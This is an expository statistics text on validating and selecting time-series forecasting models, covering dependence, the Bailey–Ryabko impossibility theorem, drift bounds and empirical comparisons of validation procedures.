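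The first term is the same for all models, the second is what we want to compare, and the third is zero on average. The last term is also zero on average if the rows are independent. In a time series it generally isn't, because $\varepsilon_i$ is part of $y_i$, and $y_i$ is an input in later rows. Those rows are in the training data, so $\tilde\mu_i$ depends slightly on $\varepsilon_i$, when it should be independent of it. The exception is the last row, which has no later rows.

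Lusompa says that this bias disappears as the series grows, but not how large it is. In the simplest case, with one previous value as the input and independent errors, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. The difference between two correct models often shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$, as it did for the constant and the straight line. Plain k-fold is biased, as Lusompa says, but the bias probably matters only for short series.

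Chance variation can cause errors as well as bias. In *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues point out that results showing that both plain and specialised procedures work for dependent data in very large samples don't account for how much the scores vary by chance in smaller ones. Many forecasters prefer to keep the time order anyway. In 2026, Cerqueira and colleagues described it as a widely held view that a credible evaluation requires test data from after the training data.

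### What the score estimates

Even with independent data, a cross-validation score is less informative about a fitted model than it seems. Suppose a bakery's sales average 24 loaves a day in the long run, and the baker forecasts sales using the mean of three past days. One possible sample is 22, 24 and 26, and another is 25, 27 and 29. Leave-one-out gives both samples a mean squared error of 6, because the score depends only on the differences between the values. But the forecast is 24 from the first sample and 27 from the second, and the second forecast's 3-loaf distance from the long-run average adds 9 to the expected squared error on a new day.

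Bates and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression with independent, normally distributed noise. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted line, while the true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients. For given inputs, the residuals and the coefficients are independent, so the score and the true error are too. Researchers could therefore estimate the error of their own fitted model just as well with the score from another sample with the same inputs. The score estimates how well the method works on average over training sets of this kind, but it doesn't show whether their own training set produced a better model than average.

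The difference between the fitted model's error and the average error matters most when a model has many parameters for the amount of data. If the number of parameters stays fixed as the sample grows, the two errors become nearly equal. The proof also assumes ordinary least squares, and the link between the cross-validation score and the fitted model's error may be closer for other methods.

The usual confidence intervals around the cross-validation score can also be too narrow. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 inputs, Bates and colleagues found that intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. The usual formula treats the held-out errors as independent, but they are not, because each observation is used for training in some rounds and for testing in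 another.

Choosing between two models is easier than estimating the error of either. Bates and colleagues cite results by Yang and by Wager that support this. An unusually noisy day tends to raise both models' errors, so much of the noise cancels out in the difference. But even a perfect estimate of the difference would only show which model has the lower expected loss, and that model may still do worse on the particular outcomes in the forecast window.

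### Better on average and better in this window

Suppose each day's oatmeal matches the previous day's with a fixed probability $p$ above 1/2, independently of earlier matches. "Repeat" then has a lower expected loss than "switch", and no other forecaster does better on average. In a window of three days, it beats "switch" if at least two of the days are matches, which has a probability of

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

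This is 0.972 for $p=0.9$, but only 0.575 for $p=0.55$. For a window with any odd number of days $w$, the probability is

$$\sum_{k=(w+1)/2}^{w}\binom{w}{k}p^k(1-p)^{w-k}.$$

(With an even number of days, the two can tie.)

| Days in the window | "Repeat" wins if $p=0.9$ | "Repeat" wins if $p=0.55$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.575 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.608 |
| 31 | above 0.999 | 0.713 |
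| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.844 |
| 365 | above 0.999 | 0.972 |

When $p=0.55$, "repeat" needs a whole year to be as safe a choice as it is over three days when $p=0.9$.

More past data cannot raise these figures, because they already assume that we know $p$ exactly. Past data only help to identify the better forecaster. Validating "repeat" and "switch" means counting matches, so the table also gives the probability that cross-validation selects "repeat" after that many scored days. If $p=0.55$, it selects "repeat" with probability 0.713 after 31 days and 0.972 after a year. The probability that the selected forecaster beats the other over the next three days is about 53% after 31 days of data, 55% after 101 days and 57% after a year. It approaches 57.5% as the record grows.

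The forecaster that is right more often in the long run can be the worse choice for tomorrow. Suppose a tasty day follows a tasty day with probability 0.9, but a bad day follows a bad day with probability only 0.3. This process is stationary if the first day has the right probabilities. "Repeat" is right on 82.5% of days in the long run, and with enough data cross-validation will almost certainly select it. But after a bad day, "switch" is right with probability 0.7. Past data can help here, but only if the candidates include a forecaster that uses them well, such as "always tasty", since a tasty day is more likely after both kinds of day.

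### The Bailey–Ryabko theorem

In these examples the process has a simple form, so a long enough record reveals its probabilities. In the 1970s, the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether this is possible for every stationary and ergodic yes/no series. A stationary process is ergodic if, with probability 1, the frequency of every finite pattern in a single endless series settles at the probability of that pattern. For example, if "tasty, tasty, bad" has a probability of 0.1, its share of all three-day stretches settles at a tenth.

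A process can be stationary without being ergodic. Suppose a household tosses a coin once to choose between a good brand of oats and a bad one, and then eats that brand forever. Before the toss, the oats on any given day have a probability of 1/2 of being tasty, but the frequency of tasty days in any one household is either 0 or 1.

For an ergodic process, anyone who watches long enough can learn the probability of every pattern. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (Morvai and Weiss, 2007) reprints Cover's question, "can we learn p fast enough?", where $p$ is the probability of the next value given everything so far. This is difficult because every day brings a new, longer history to interpret.

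David Bailey answered no in a Stanford thesis in 1976, and Boris Ryabko did so independently in 1988. Bailey never published the proof, and Ryabko's paper only sketched one. Györfi and colleagues therefore published a full proof in 1998. Let $\hat p_n$ be a forecaster's probability that the next value is 1. For every forecaster there is a stationary ergodic yes/no process for which

$$P\left(\limsup_{n\to\infty}\Big|\hat p_n-P(y_{n+1}=1\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\Big|\ge\tfrac14\right)\ge\tfrac18.$$

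In words, there is a probability of at least 1/8 that errors of 1/4 or more keep occurring, however long the record becomes.

The proof builds such a process for any given forecaster. The process can be pictured as a person on an endless staircase. From step 0 the person always goes to step 1 and then to step 2. From step 2 onward, the person flips a fair coin each day and either climbs one more step or falls back to step 0. Every step has a permanent label, 0 or 1, and the forecaster sees only the labels.

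1. Steps 0 and 1 have the label 0, and all even steps from 2 upwards have the label 1. The labels 0, 0, 1 in a row therefore show that the person has just gone from step 0 to step 2. In a series that starts at step 0, the forecaster can work out every position so far.
2. The labels of steps 3, 5, 7 and so on are still open, and the proof sets them one by one. To set the label of step $2k+1$, consider the first day on which the person reaches step $2k$. Nobody has seen the next step's label yet, so it has had no influence on the forecast.
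3. Tomorrow the person is equally likely to be on step 0 and on step $2k+1$. If step $2k+1$ has the label 0, the probability of a 1 tomorrow is 0. If it has the label 1, the probability is 1/2.
4. The series starts at step 0 with probability 1/4. In these cases, the forecast on that first day at step $2k$ is either at least 1/4 or below it, so one of the two possibilities has a total probability of at least 1/8.
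5. If a forecast of at least 1/4 is the more likely case, label the step 0. Otherwise, label it 1. In the more likely case, the forecast is then wrong by at least 1/4.

The same happens for every $k$, so the errors never stop. The labels are fixed from the start, and the process does not drift. Like Putnam's series, the process is designed to make one particular forecaster fail, and another forecaster might predict it well. Cross-validation with any fixed list of candidates is also a forecaster, so some staircase makes it fail in this way.

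These failures become very rare. The person is on step $2k$ on a fraction $4^{-k}$ of all days, so step 20 comes up about once in a million days, or once every 2,900 years. An error of 1/4 in a probability also doesn't have to mean a wrong prediction. If the forecast is 0.3 and the true probability is 0, a forecaster who predicts the more likely value will still be right.

### Errors averaged over time

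Because the errors can become rare, their average can still go to zero. Morvai and Weiss (2005), in *Forward Estimation for Ergodic Time Series*, give a simple forecaster that achieves this for every stationary ergodic series with finitely many possible values. It looks for the longest recent pattern that has already occurred often enough, and predicts the average of what followed. Morvai and Weiss prove three things:

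- The average error over all days so far goes to zero with probability 1.
- The probability that the error on day $n$ exceeds any fixed size goes to zero as $n$ grows.
- The error itself goes to zero with probability 1 if the influence of the distant past fades away in a certain uniform sense. This includes every process in which only a fixed number of recent days matter.

The second result is consistent with the Bailey–Ryabko theorem, because large errors can become less and less likely on any given day and still occur infinitely often. A baker with a long record can therefore expect large errors to be rare in the long run, but can't rule out one in today's forecast.

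The results also describe only what happens as the number of observations, $n$, grows without bound. With the settings in the proof, the forecaster looks for patterns of at most $0.1\log_2 n$ days in a yes/no series, with a minimum of one day. It therefore uses only the latest value until it has about a million observations, and it needs about a billion before it looks for patterns of three days.

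Another way around the theorem is to forecast only on certain days. Morvai found a rule for choosing these days so that the errors go to zero for every stationary ergodic yes/no series. But the waits between forecasts become impractically long. For a series as unpredictable as a fair coin, the forecast days grow roughly like 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with almost 20,000 digits.

The positive results support using average loss over a long record to choose a model. In an ergodic process, the average losses of "repeat" and "switch" settle at their expected values, so cross-validation eventually selects the better of the two unless they are equally good. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that stationarity and ergodicity alone can't guarantee that any method's forecasts will eventually become and stay reliable. A forecaster can still succeed on all processes of a limited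 kind, so the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary autoregressive models are hard to learn.

### When a stationary model only has to be good enough

Few people who use stationary models believe that the stock market, for example, is stationary. They hope that some stationary model will predict it well enough. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process*, ask whether one forecaster can succeed on every process that some stationary ergodic model predicts well, even if the process itself is not stationary. Success here means that the average extra loss per day, compared with knowing the true probabilities, goes to zero.

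They prove that there is no such forecaster, because the assumption excludes nothing. For every yes/no series, however irregular, some stationary ergodic model predicts it well. To build one, take another staircase, with steps numbered from 1. From step $j$ the model climbs to step $j+1$ with probability

$$\frac{j^2}{(j+1)^2}$$

and otherwise returns to step 1. Label each step with the value of the series on that day, so that step 5 has the label of day five. The model starts on step 1 with a probability of about 0.61. The probabilities of climbing multiply to $1/n^2$ by day $n$, so the model gives the first $n$ days of the series a probability of at least $0.61/n^2$.

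The model's loss, measured in bits as for Putnam's series, is at most about 18 in the first year, compared with 365 for a forecaster that always predicts 50%. The model's average daily loss goes to zero as the series continues.

Putnam's argument then completes the proof, because for every forecaster it gives a series on which that forecaster loses at least one bit per day. The stationary model with the right labels loses almost nothing on the same series, but nobody could write down those labels without already knowing the series.

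The result changes if the model that is good enough must be simpler. The staircase can store a whole series because it has infinitely many steps. If we only consider models with finitely many hidden states, or models that use a fixed number of past values, there is a single forecaster that succeeds whenever one of them does. Someone who hopes that a stationary model will be good enough must therefore also assume something about its complexity.

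## What goes wrong when the process changes

In a stationary process, a model's expected loss is the same in the forecast window as in the validation period. If the process drifts, expected losses can change between the two periods, and the model that performed best in validation may no longer be the best one for forecasting, however long the validation period is.

### The cost of drift

Let $L_k$ be the expected loss of model $k$ over the validation period and $L'_k$ its expected loss over the forecast window. Let $s$ be the model that cross-validation selects and $b$ the model that is best in the forecast window. Suppose that:

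- The past comparison is accurate to $\varepsilon$, so that $L_s\le L_k+\varepsilon$ for every model $k$. This holds if every validation score is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the expected loss it estimates.
- No model's expected loss shifts by more than $\Delta$, so that $|L'_k-L_k|\le\Delta$ for every $k$.

Three steps then limit how far the selected model can fall behind:

1. The selected model gets worse by at most $\Delta$, so $L'_s\le L_s+\Delta$.
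2. In the past it was at most $\varepsilon$ worse than model $b$, so $L_s\le L_b+\varepsilon$.
3. Model $b$ improves by at most $\Delta$, so $L_b\le L'_b+\Delta$.

Together these give

$$L'_s\le L'_b+\varepsilon+2\Delta.$$

More data reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $\Delta$. For independent draws, Sterkenburg and Grünwald's $\sqrt{(\log m)/n}$ can serve as $\varepsilon$, which is about 0.06 with 50 candidates and 1,000 observations. If error rates can shift by $\Delta = 0.05$, the selected model's error rate is on average within 0.16 of the best candidate's. A million observations would reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.002, but the bound would still be about 0.10.

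The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the selected model gets worse while the competing model improves. Often both losses rise or fall together. A flu wave may make every forecast of hospital admissions less accurate without changing which one is best.

The ranking therefore depends on the difference between the two models' expected losses. Suppose model A had a lower expected loss than model B in the past. B is better in the forecast window exactly when the difference has shifted in B's favour by more than A's past margin. The difference can shift by at most $2\Delta$, so A remains better if its past margin was above $2\Delta$.

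Suppose each day's oatmeal has matched the previous day's with probability 0.9. Forecasting "repeat" has had an expected loss of 0.1 and forecasting "switch" one of 0.9, a difference of 0.8. If the probability of a match falls to 0.6, the losses become 0.4 and 0.6. The difference shrinks by 0.6, but "repeat" is still better. If the probability falls to 0.1 instead, the losses become 0.9 and 0.1. The difference has then shifted by 1.6, twice its original size, and "switch" is better. "Repeat" has only a 0.3% chance of beating "switch" over the next seven days, even though almost any record from before the change would have favoured it.

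### Why past data cannot reveal the shift

In one hypothetical kitchen, the probability of a match stays at 0.9. In another, it is 0.9 through tonight and 0.1 from tomorrow. Every possible record up to tonight has the same probability in both kitchens, so no calculation based on the record, however long, can distinguish the two, even though $\Delta$ is 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

A forecaster can measure how much losses shifted between past periods, but needs an assumption to draw conclusions about the next shift. For example, suppose there have been 40 past shifts, and the forecaster assumes that every ordering by size of those 40 and the next one is equally likely. The next shift then has a 1 in 41 chance of being the largest. This assumption may be sensible for a bakery in an ordinary month, but not when a competitor is about to open next door.

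### Gradual drift

When a process drifts gradually, validation scores tend to be too good because the forecast window is further from the training data than the held-out values were. Suppose a bakery's weekly sales rise steadily from 1 to 9 loaves over nine weeks, and a model predicts the mean of its training data. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives an average error of 2.5 loaves, but in week ten the model forecasts 5 loaves and the bakery sells 10, an error of 5.

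Rolling-origin validation does only slightly better, with an average error of 2.75. In its early rounds, the training span is so short that the mean hasn't fallen far behind the series. The last round alone has an error of 4.5, which is much closer to the error in forecasting the next value.

### Sudden breaks

Validation scores are unaffected by a break after the last observation, and they mix two processes if the break comes earlier. Suppose "repeat" and "switch" have been scored for 100 days when the probability of a match drops from 0.9 to 0.1. "Switch" is then about 80 errors behind and gains 0.8 errors a day on average, so it needs about 100 days to catch up. If only the latest 20 days count, it needs about 10 days. The shorter record responds faster, but it is also more likely to favour the wrong model by chance when nothing has changed.

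### Recurring regimes

Some processes switch back and forth between a few regimes. Suppose one cook works two thirds of the time and produces matches with probability 0.9, while the other produces them with probability 0.2. Over a long record about 67% of days are matches, so cross-validation selects "repeat", which is the wrong choice when the second cook is working. The most useful data for those days come from the second cook's earlier shifts, even if they were months ago.

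Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, found something similar in US stock returns. They selected models by their errors over the latest 32 months, the latest 128 months or all available history. The shortest record worked best in the 1990 recession, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. One explanation they offer is that a long record can include an earlier crisis that resembles the present one more closely than recent months do.

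### Changes caused by the forecasts

People act on forecasts, and their actions can change the process being forecast. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976, in what economists call the Lucas critique. Statistical relations in past data reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time, and people may behave differently once a government uses those relations to choose a new policy.

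Investors face the same problem when a predictor of stock prices becomes widely known. Capponi and colleagues cite evidence that the returns to such predictors then decline. The validation scores come from a period when few people were trading on the pattern, so they can be too optimistic about the future even if they were accurate for that period.

Acting on forecasts can also hide errors. A baker who bakes only as many loaves as the model predicts can never sell more than that. If the forecast is too low, the bakery sells out, and sales match the forecast even though demand was higher.

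### How much of the past to use

If old data are misleading, a forecaster can drop them, but a shorter training span leaves more random error. Suppose a baker estimates the current level of sales by averaging the last $k$ days. Daily sales vary independently around the level with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the level moves by at most $\delta$ a day. The average then has a random error of about $\sigma/\sqrt k$. The oldest of the $k$ values can differ from tomorrow's level by up to $\delta k$, so drift adds at most that much. The total is of the order

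$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt k}+\delta k.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma/(2k^{3/2})=\delta$, so the best span is

$$k=\left(\frac{\sigma}{2\delta}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.001$, this is about 63 days.

| Days averaged | Random error | Limit on error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 63 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 250 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
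| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.032 |

If the drift is eight times as fast, the best span is a quarter as long, about 16 days. A guess at $\delta$ that is wrong by a factor of two still gives a reasonable span, because using even half or twice the best span raises the total by less than 15%. But the formula assumes that the level keeps moving by at most $\delta$ a day, and no choice of $k$ protects the baker against a sudden jump tomorrow.

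In *Predictive, finite-sample model choice for time series under stationarity and non-stationarity*, Kley, Preuß and Fryzlewicz (2019) give a similar rule for autoregressive models whose coefficients change smoothly. They treat the change as a fixed curve stretched over the whole series of $T$ observations, so the coefficients change less from one observation to the next when $T$ is larger. The best span is then of order $T^{2/3}$. The baker's formula gives the same order, since $\delta$ is proportional to $1/T$ here. Kley and colleagues warn that the rule gives little practical guidance, because the constant in front of $T^{2/3}$ depends on how the coefficients change, which is unknown.

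Ignoring the drift sometimes gives the best forecasts. Kley and colleagues simulate a series in which each value depends on the previous two, with slowly changing coefficients. With 50 observations, the best forecasts come from a stationary model that uses only one past value. With 500, a stationary model with two past values is best. Fitting the correct model to recent data alone helps only with 5,000 observations. A statistical test may detect drift well before there are enough data to benefit from modelling it, so a test for stationarity is a poor way to choose a forecasting model.

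### Longer spans for more complex models

The best span also depends on the model. Capponi and colleagues prove that a fitted model's expected squared error, beyond what even the best possible forecast would have, is at most a constant times the sum of three parts:

- the error that remains even with the best parameters, because the model is too simple;
- the random error from fitting the parameters on limited data;
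- the largest difference between the process during any part of the training span and the process in the forecast window.

A complex model reduces the error that comes from oversimplifying, but it needs more data to control the random error, so it must be fitted to a longer span of past data. In one example, the true relation is a straight line with a drifting slope plus a small fixed wave. If the drift becomes 32 times slower, the best span becomes about 5.7 times as long for a linear model and 8 times as long for a flexible model that can follow the wave. The flexible model is the better choice when the drift is slow. When the drift is fast, it cannot use enough data to learn the wave accurately, and the linear model has the lower error bound.

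In each of the three recessions between 1990 and 2009, a linear model fitted on the latest 64 months did better in more than half of the 17 US industries studied than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted on all available history.

### Which validation procedure gives the most accurate scores

Two studies from 2019 and 2020 compared validation procedures on changing time series. Both held out the end of each series, used the rest to estimate a model's error, and compared that estimate with the model's actual error on the held-out part.

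In the 2020 version of their study, Cerqueira and colleagues tested eleven procedures on 174 real series, hiding the last 30% of each. Blocked cross-validation ranked best on average for the 97 series that a statistical test classified as stationary. For the other 77, which were changing, a hold-out repeated at ten random dates ranked best. Each repetition fits the model on the 60% of the available data just before the date and scores it on the 10% just after.

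The ranking depends partly on the collection of series. In the 2019 preprint, which used 62 series, Cerqueira and colleagues found that plain k-fold cross-validation had the best average rank on the stationary ones, but it was among the worst in the larger collection. On changing series, the two hold-out methods did best in the preprint, and the preferred procedure was similar in the larger collection. Across all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate errors, while procedures that kept the time order tended to overestimate them.

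We can't tell exactly how much a real series is drifting, so Schnaubelt (2019) simulated series with known drift in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*. Each simulation generated 10,000 values from an autoregressive process and held out the last 20%. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error of the loss estimates over 1,000 simulations with a linear model. The loss is the percentage of the variance that the model fails to explain, so the errors are in percentage points.

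| What changes | Random k-fold | Blocked k-fold | Rolling-origin, scored on the next block | Rolling-origin, scored on all later data | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients jump at random | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in a cycle | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
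| Average level jumps at random | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |

Keeping the data in time order helps when the coefficients shrink or jump, because recent data are then the best guide to the withheld data. When the coefficients follow a cycle, older data can be just as relevant and cross-validation uses more of them, so keeping the order doesn't help.

The best validation method also depends on how strong the drift is. In series of 10,000 values with steadily shrinking coefficients, Schnaubelt found little difference between cross-validation and rolling-origin validation when the total decline was below about 6%. Rolling-origin procedures were the most accurate between 6% and 18%, and a single hold-out at the end of the series was the most accurate above 18%. With a decline of 10% and fewer than about 2,000 values, blocked cross-validation was among the best, because random error mattered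 more than drift.

Schnaubelt also tested the procedures on shares in the S&P 500 index from 1990 to 2015, using models that predicted whether a share would beat the median return that day. For a random forest, the error rate estimated by random k-fold was off by about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for rolling-origin validation scored on all later data. The difference is substantial because models for this task are typically right only about 54% of the time, four points better than guessing.

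All these results describe how accurately a procedure estimates the error of one model. A procedure that underestimates every model's error by the same amount would do badly in such a test but still select the best model.

### Kuznetsov and Mohri's discrepancy

Several theorems replace the single number $\Delta$ with a more detailed measure of drift. Kuznetsov and Mohri use a quantity called the discrepancy, which lets the forecaster give more weight to some past days than to others. Let $h_t$ be the model in use on day $t$, and let $\mathcal L_t(h_t)$ be its expected loss on that day given everything before it. For weights $q_1,\dots,q_T$ that add up to 1, the discrepancy is

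$$\operatorname{disc}(q)=\sup_{h_1,\dots,h_T}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t\big(\mathcal L_{T+1}(h_t)-\mathcal L_t(h_t)\big)\right|.$$

This formula compares tomorrow's expected loss with the weighted average of past expected losses. The supremum is the worst case over all sequences of models the forecaster's method could have produced. The formula also appears in *Time Series Prediction* (2017), a paper on stock prices.

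If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\sum_t q_t\,\mathcal L_{T+1}(h_t)\le\sum_t q_t\,\ell_t(h_t)+\operatorname{disc}(q)+\sqrt{2\log(1/\alpha)\sum_t q_t^2},$$

where $\ell_t(h_t)$ is the loss that actually occurred on day $t$. The left-hand side is the expected loss tomorrow of someone who picks one of the past models at random with these weights. The last term covers bad luck in the observed losses. It is larger when the weight falls on only a few days.

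Suppose the probability of a match was 0.9 for 180 days, has been 0.1 for the last 20, and will be 0.1 tomorrow. If all 200 days have equal weight, the discrepancy for "repeat" and "switch" is 0.72, and the last term is 0.17 at 95% confidence. If all the weight is on the last 20 days, the discrepancy is zero and the last term rises to 0.55, so the sum of the two falls from 0.89 to 0.55.

The theorem doesn't require the process to be stationary or the influence of the past to fade. However, the discrepancy includes tomorrow's expected loss, which nobody can observe. Kuznetsov and Mohri therefore assume that tomorrow will resemble the most recent stretch of data. They can then estimate how far the older data differ from that stretch and use the estimate to choose the weights. In the example, this means assuming that the probability won't jump back to 0.9 overnight.

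### A guarantee that the same model wins again

Kley and colleagues prove something closer to what a forecaster wants to know, which is whether the winner on past data will also win next time. Their procedure chooses between a stationary model fitted on all the data and a local one fitted only on recent data:

1. Set aside the last $2m$ observations as two validation windows of length $m$.
2. On the earlier window, choose the best stationary model and the best local model. This settles the number of past values each one uses and the training span of the local model.
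3. Compare these two models on the later window. Choose the local one only if the stationary one's mean squared error is larger by at least a set percentage.

The forecast window also has length $m$. The theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the comparison has the same result there as in the later validation window. If the data have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the number of past values and the forecast distance stay bounded, the limit has the form

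$$1-c_1|\mathcal N|\left(e^{-c_2m^{1/4}}+m\,e^{-c_3N^{1/3}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the set of training spans considered for the local model, $N$ is the shortest of them, and the constants depend on the process. This approaches 1 as $m$ and $N$ grow, but slowly, since $m$ has to be 16 times as large to double $m^{1/4}$.

The theorem assumes that the relations between neighbouring values change smoothly and at a limited rate, and that the influence of the past fades quickly. It also assumes that the two kinds of model differ clearly in expected error, relative to the required percentage, and that the series is long compared with $m$. Under these conditions, drift from one window to the next is too small to overturn the result, as it is when the past margin is larger than $2\Delta$.

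The simulations show how much the margin matters. In one process, each value equals the previous one times a coefficient, plus noise. The coefficient cycles twice between 0.61 and 0.99 over the series. The results below are for one-step forecasts in 10,000 simulations.

| Observations | Length of each window | Required advantage of the local model | Same result in both windows |
|---|---|---|---|
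| 100 | 12 | 1% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 88 | 20% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 627 | none | 99% |
| 10,000 | 627 | 5% | 49% |

With 100 observations, the validation result was hardly better than a coin toss. The 99% agreement with 1,000 observations is less impressive than it looks, because the local model almost never had a 20% advantage in either window. With 10,000 observations, the local model was nearly always better in both windows, but its advantage was at least 5% almost always in the validation window and only about half the time in the forecast window. During the forecast window, the coefficient was returning towards its average, where a stationary model does less badly.

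### Letting the data choose how far to look back

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a method that decides separately for each pair of models how much of the validation record to use. Capponi and colleagues extended it into an algorithm called ATOMS, short for Adaptive Tournament Model Selection. To compare two models, ATOMS computes their average difference in loss over the latest month, the latest two months and so on. For each length it estimates two costs:

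- The cost of limited data is a margin for random error, which shrinks as the record gets longer.
- The cost of stale data is the largest disagreement with any shorter record, after subtracting the random error of both.

ATOMS uses the record length with the smallest total of the margin for random error and the estimated error from stale data. In the earlier example, with days instead of months, the match probability is 0.9 for 180 days and then 0.1 for 20 days. The error rate of "repeat" is about 0.8 higher than that of "switch" over the last 20 days, but about 0.64 lower over all 200. If the margin for random error is 0.3 for the last 20 days and 0.1 for the full record, random error can explain only 0.4 of the 1.44 gap between these results. The estimated error from stale data is therefore at least 1.04 for the full record, which brings its total to at least 1.14. The total for the last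 20 days is 0.3 if shorter records give consistent results, so ATOMS uses those 20 days and selects "switch".

When there are many candidates, ATOMS picks one at random and compares it with all the others. Those that beat it go on to the next round, and if none does, it wins. The expected number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

Let $\mathcal E(f)$ be a model's expected squared error in the forecast period beyond that of the best possible forecast. With $\Lambda$ candidates, the selected model $\hat f$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

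$$\mathcal E(\hat f)\le C\left[\min_\lambda\mathcal E(f_\lambda)+\log\frac{\Lambda t}{\alpha}\,\min_{\ell}\left(D_\ell+\frac1{B_\ell}\right)\right].$$

Here $t$ is the number of the forecast period, and $B_\ell$ is the number of validation observations in the $\ell$ periods before it. $D_\ell$ measures how much the process changes, as the largest difference between an event's probability in any of those periods and its probability in the forecast period. The constant $C$ depends on the range of the data. It also multiplies the best candidate's error, so the selected model may be several times further from the ideal forecast than the best candidate is.

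The theorem assumes that observations are bounded and independent, and that their distribution stays the same within each period. The distribution can change in any way between periods. Han and colleagues' earlier analysis also required the distribution of the models' inputs to stay fixed, so that only the relation between inputs and outcomes could change.

ATOMS doesn't require advance knowledge of the drift, but the bound is small only if the forecast period resembles the periods just before it. Every choice of $\ell$ includes the latest period, so the bound can't be smaller than a term proportional to $D_1$, the difference between that period and the forecast period. If a break happens between the last observation and the forecast, no choice of $\ell$ helps. Capponi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $V$ if all that is known is that past distributions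 are within a distance $V$ of the present one.

The test of ATOMS used the 17 industries, with linear models and random forests fitted on periods ranging from one month to all available history. Each score is the fraction by which the forecasts reduce squared error compared with always forecasting zero, so a negative score means the forecasts did worse than that baseline.

| How the model is selected | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
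|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Lowest loss, latest 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Lowest loss, latest 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Lowest loss, all history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, latest 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

Unlike the two earlier comparisons, this one measures how well the selected models forecast. Over the whole period, ATOMS explained 14% more than the best fixed record and 40% more than cross-validation. In an investment strategy based on the forecasts, the monthly return per unit of risk was 0.33 with ATOMS and 0.30 with the best fixed record.

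In the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions, ATOMS beat the best fixed record by only 0.002. But the best fixed record differed each time, and an investor would have had to know in advance which to use. The clearest gain came in the 1990 recession, but that recession lasted only five months in these data, so it is weak evidence about how ATOMS would handle the next sudden change.

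## How often the past winner wins again

Theorems can bound how far the selected model falls behind the best one, but how often it is the best is an empirical question. To answer it, researchers set aside the end of each real series, choose a model using the rest, and check which model forecasts the set-aside part best.

### Fifty models on 3,111 series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) ran this test on 3,111 series in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*. Most of these (2,937) are daily series from the M4 forecasting competition that have at least 500 values and cover subjects such as finance, industry and demographics. The candidates were 50 autoregressive models, built using various settings of 11 learning algorithms, including random forests, neural networks and linear regression.

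The researchers used each of ten validation procedures to select a model based on the first 70% of every series. They then compared the selected model's root mean squared error on the last 30% with that of the model that did best there. The table shows six of the procedures. "Extra error" is the median percentage by which the selected model's error exceeded the best model's, counting zero when they were the same model.

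| Procedure | Picked the winner | Extra error, all series | Under 1,000 values | Over 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked k-fold | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Rolling-origin, growing span | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Random k-fold | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Repeated hold-out | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Rolling-origin, fixed span | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.28% |
| Single hold-out | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

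Validation picks the best model for a series more often than a random pick, which would be right 2% of the time, but it still picks a different model on at least nine series out of ten. However, the selected model's error is typically within 0.6% of the best model's.

Both can be true because many of the candidates are nearly the same. The list includes random forests with 250 trees and with 500, which usually make very similar forecasts. Suppose ten of the 50 models have errors within 0.6% of each other and the other 40 are much worse. A procedure that always rejects the 40 but picks at random among the ten finds the winner 10% of the time, and its error is never more than 0.6% above the winner's. If the ten have exactly the same expected error, the winner is random, and no amount of past data can raise the 10%.

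The small losses are medians, and some series lost much more. For rolling-origin validation with a growing span, the middle half of the losses covers 0.68 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the series lost 0.68% or more. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter of the short series lost 5.8% or more with a single hold-out. Cerqueira and colleagues found some large losses with every procedure.

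Short series are harder because the scores contain more random error and the models have less data to learn from. The best procedure's loss was about five times as large on series with fewer than 1,000 values as on longer ones. The single hold-out did worst in both groups, and Cerqueira and colleagues advise against it unless the series is long.

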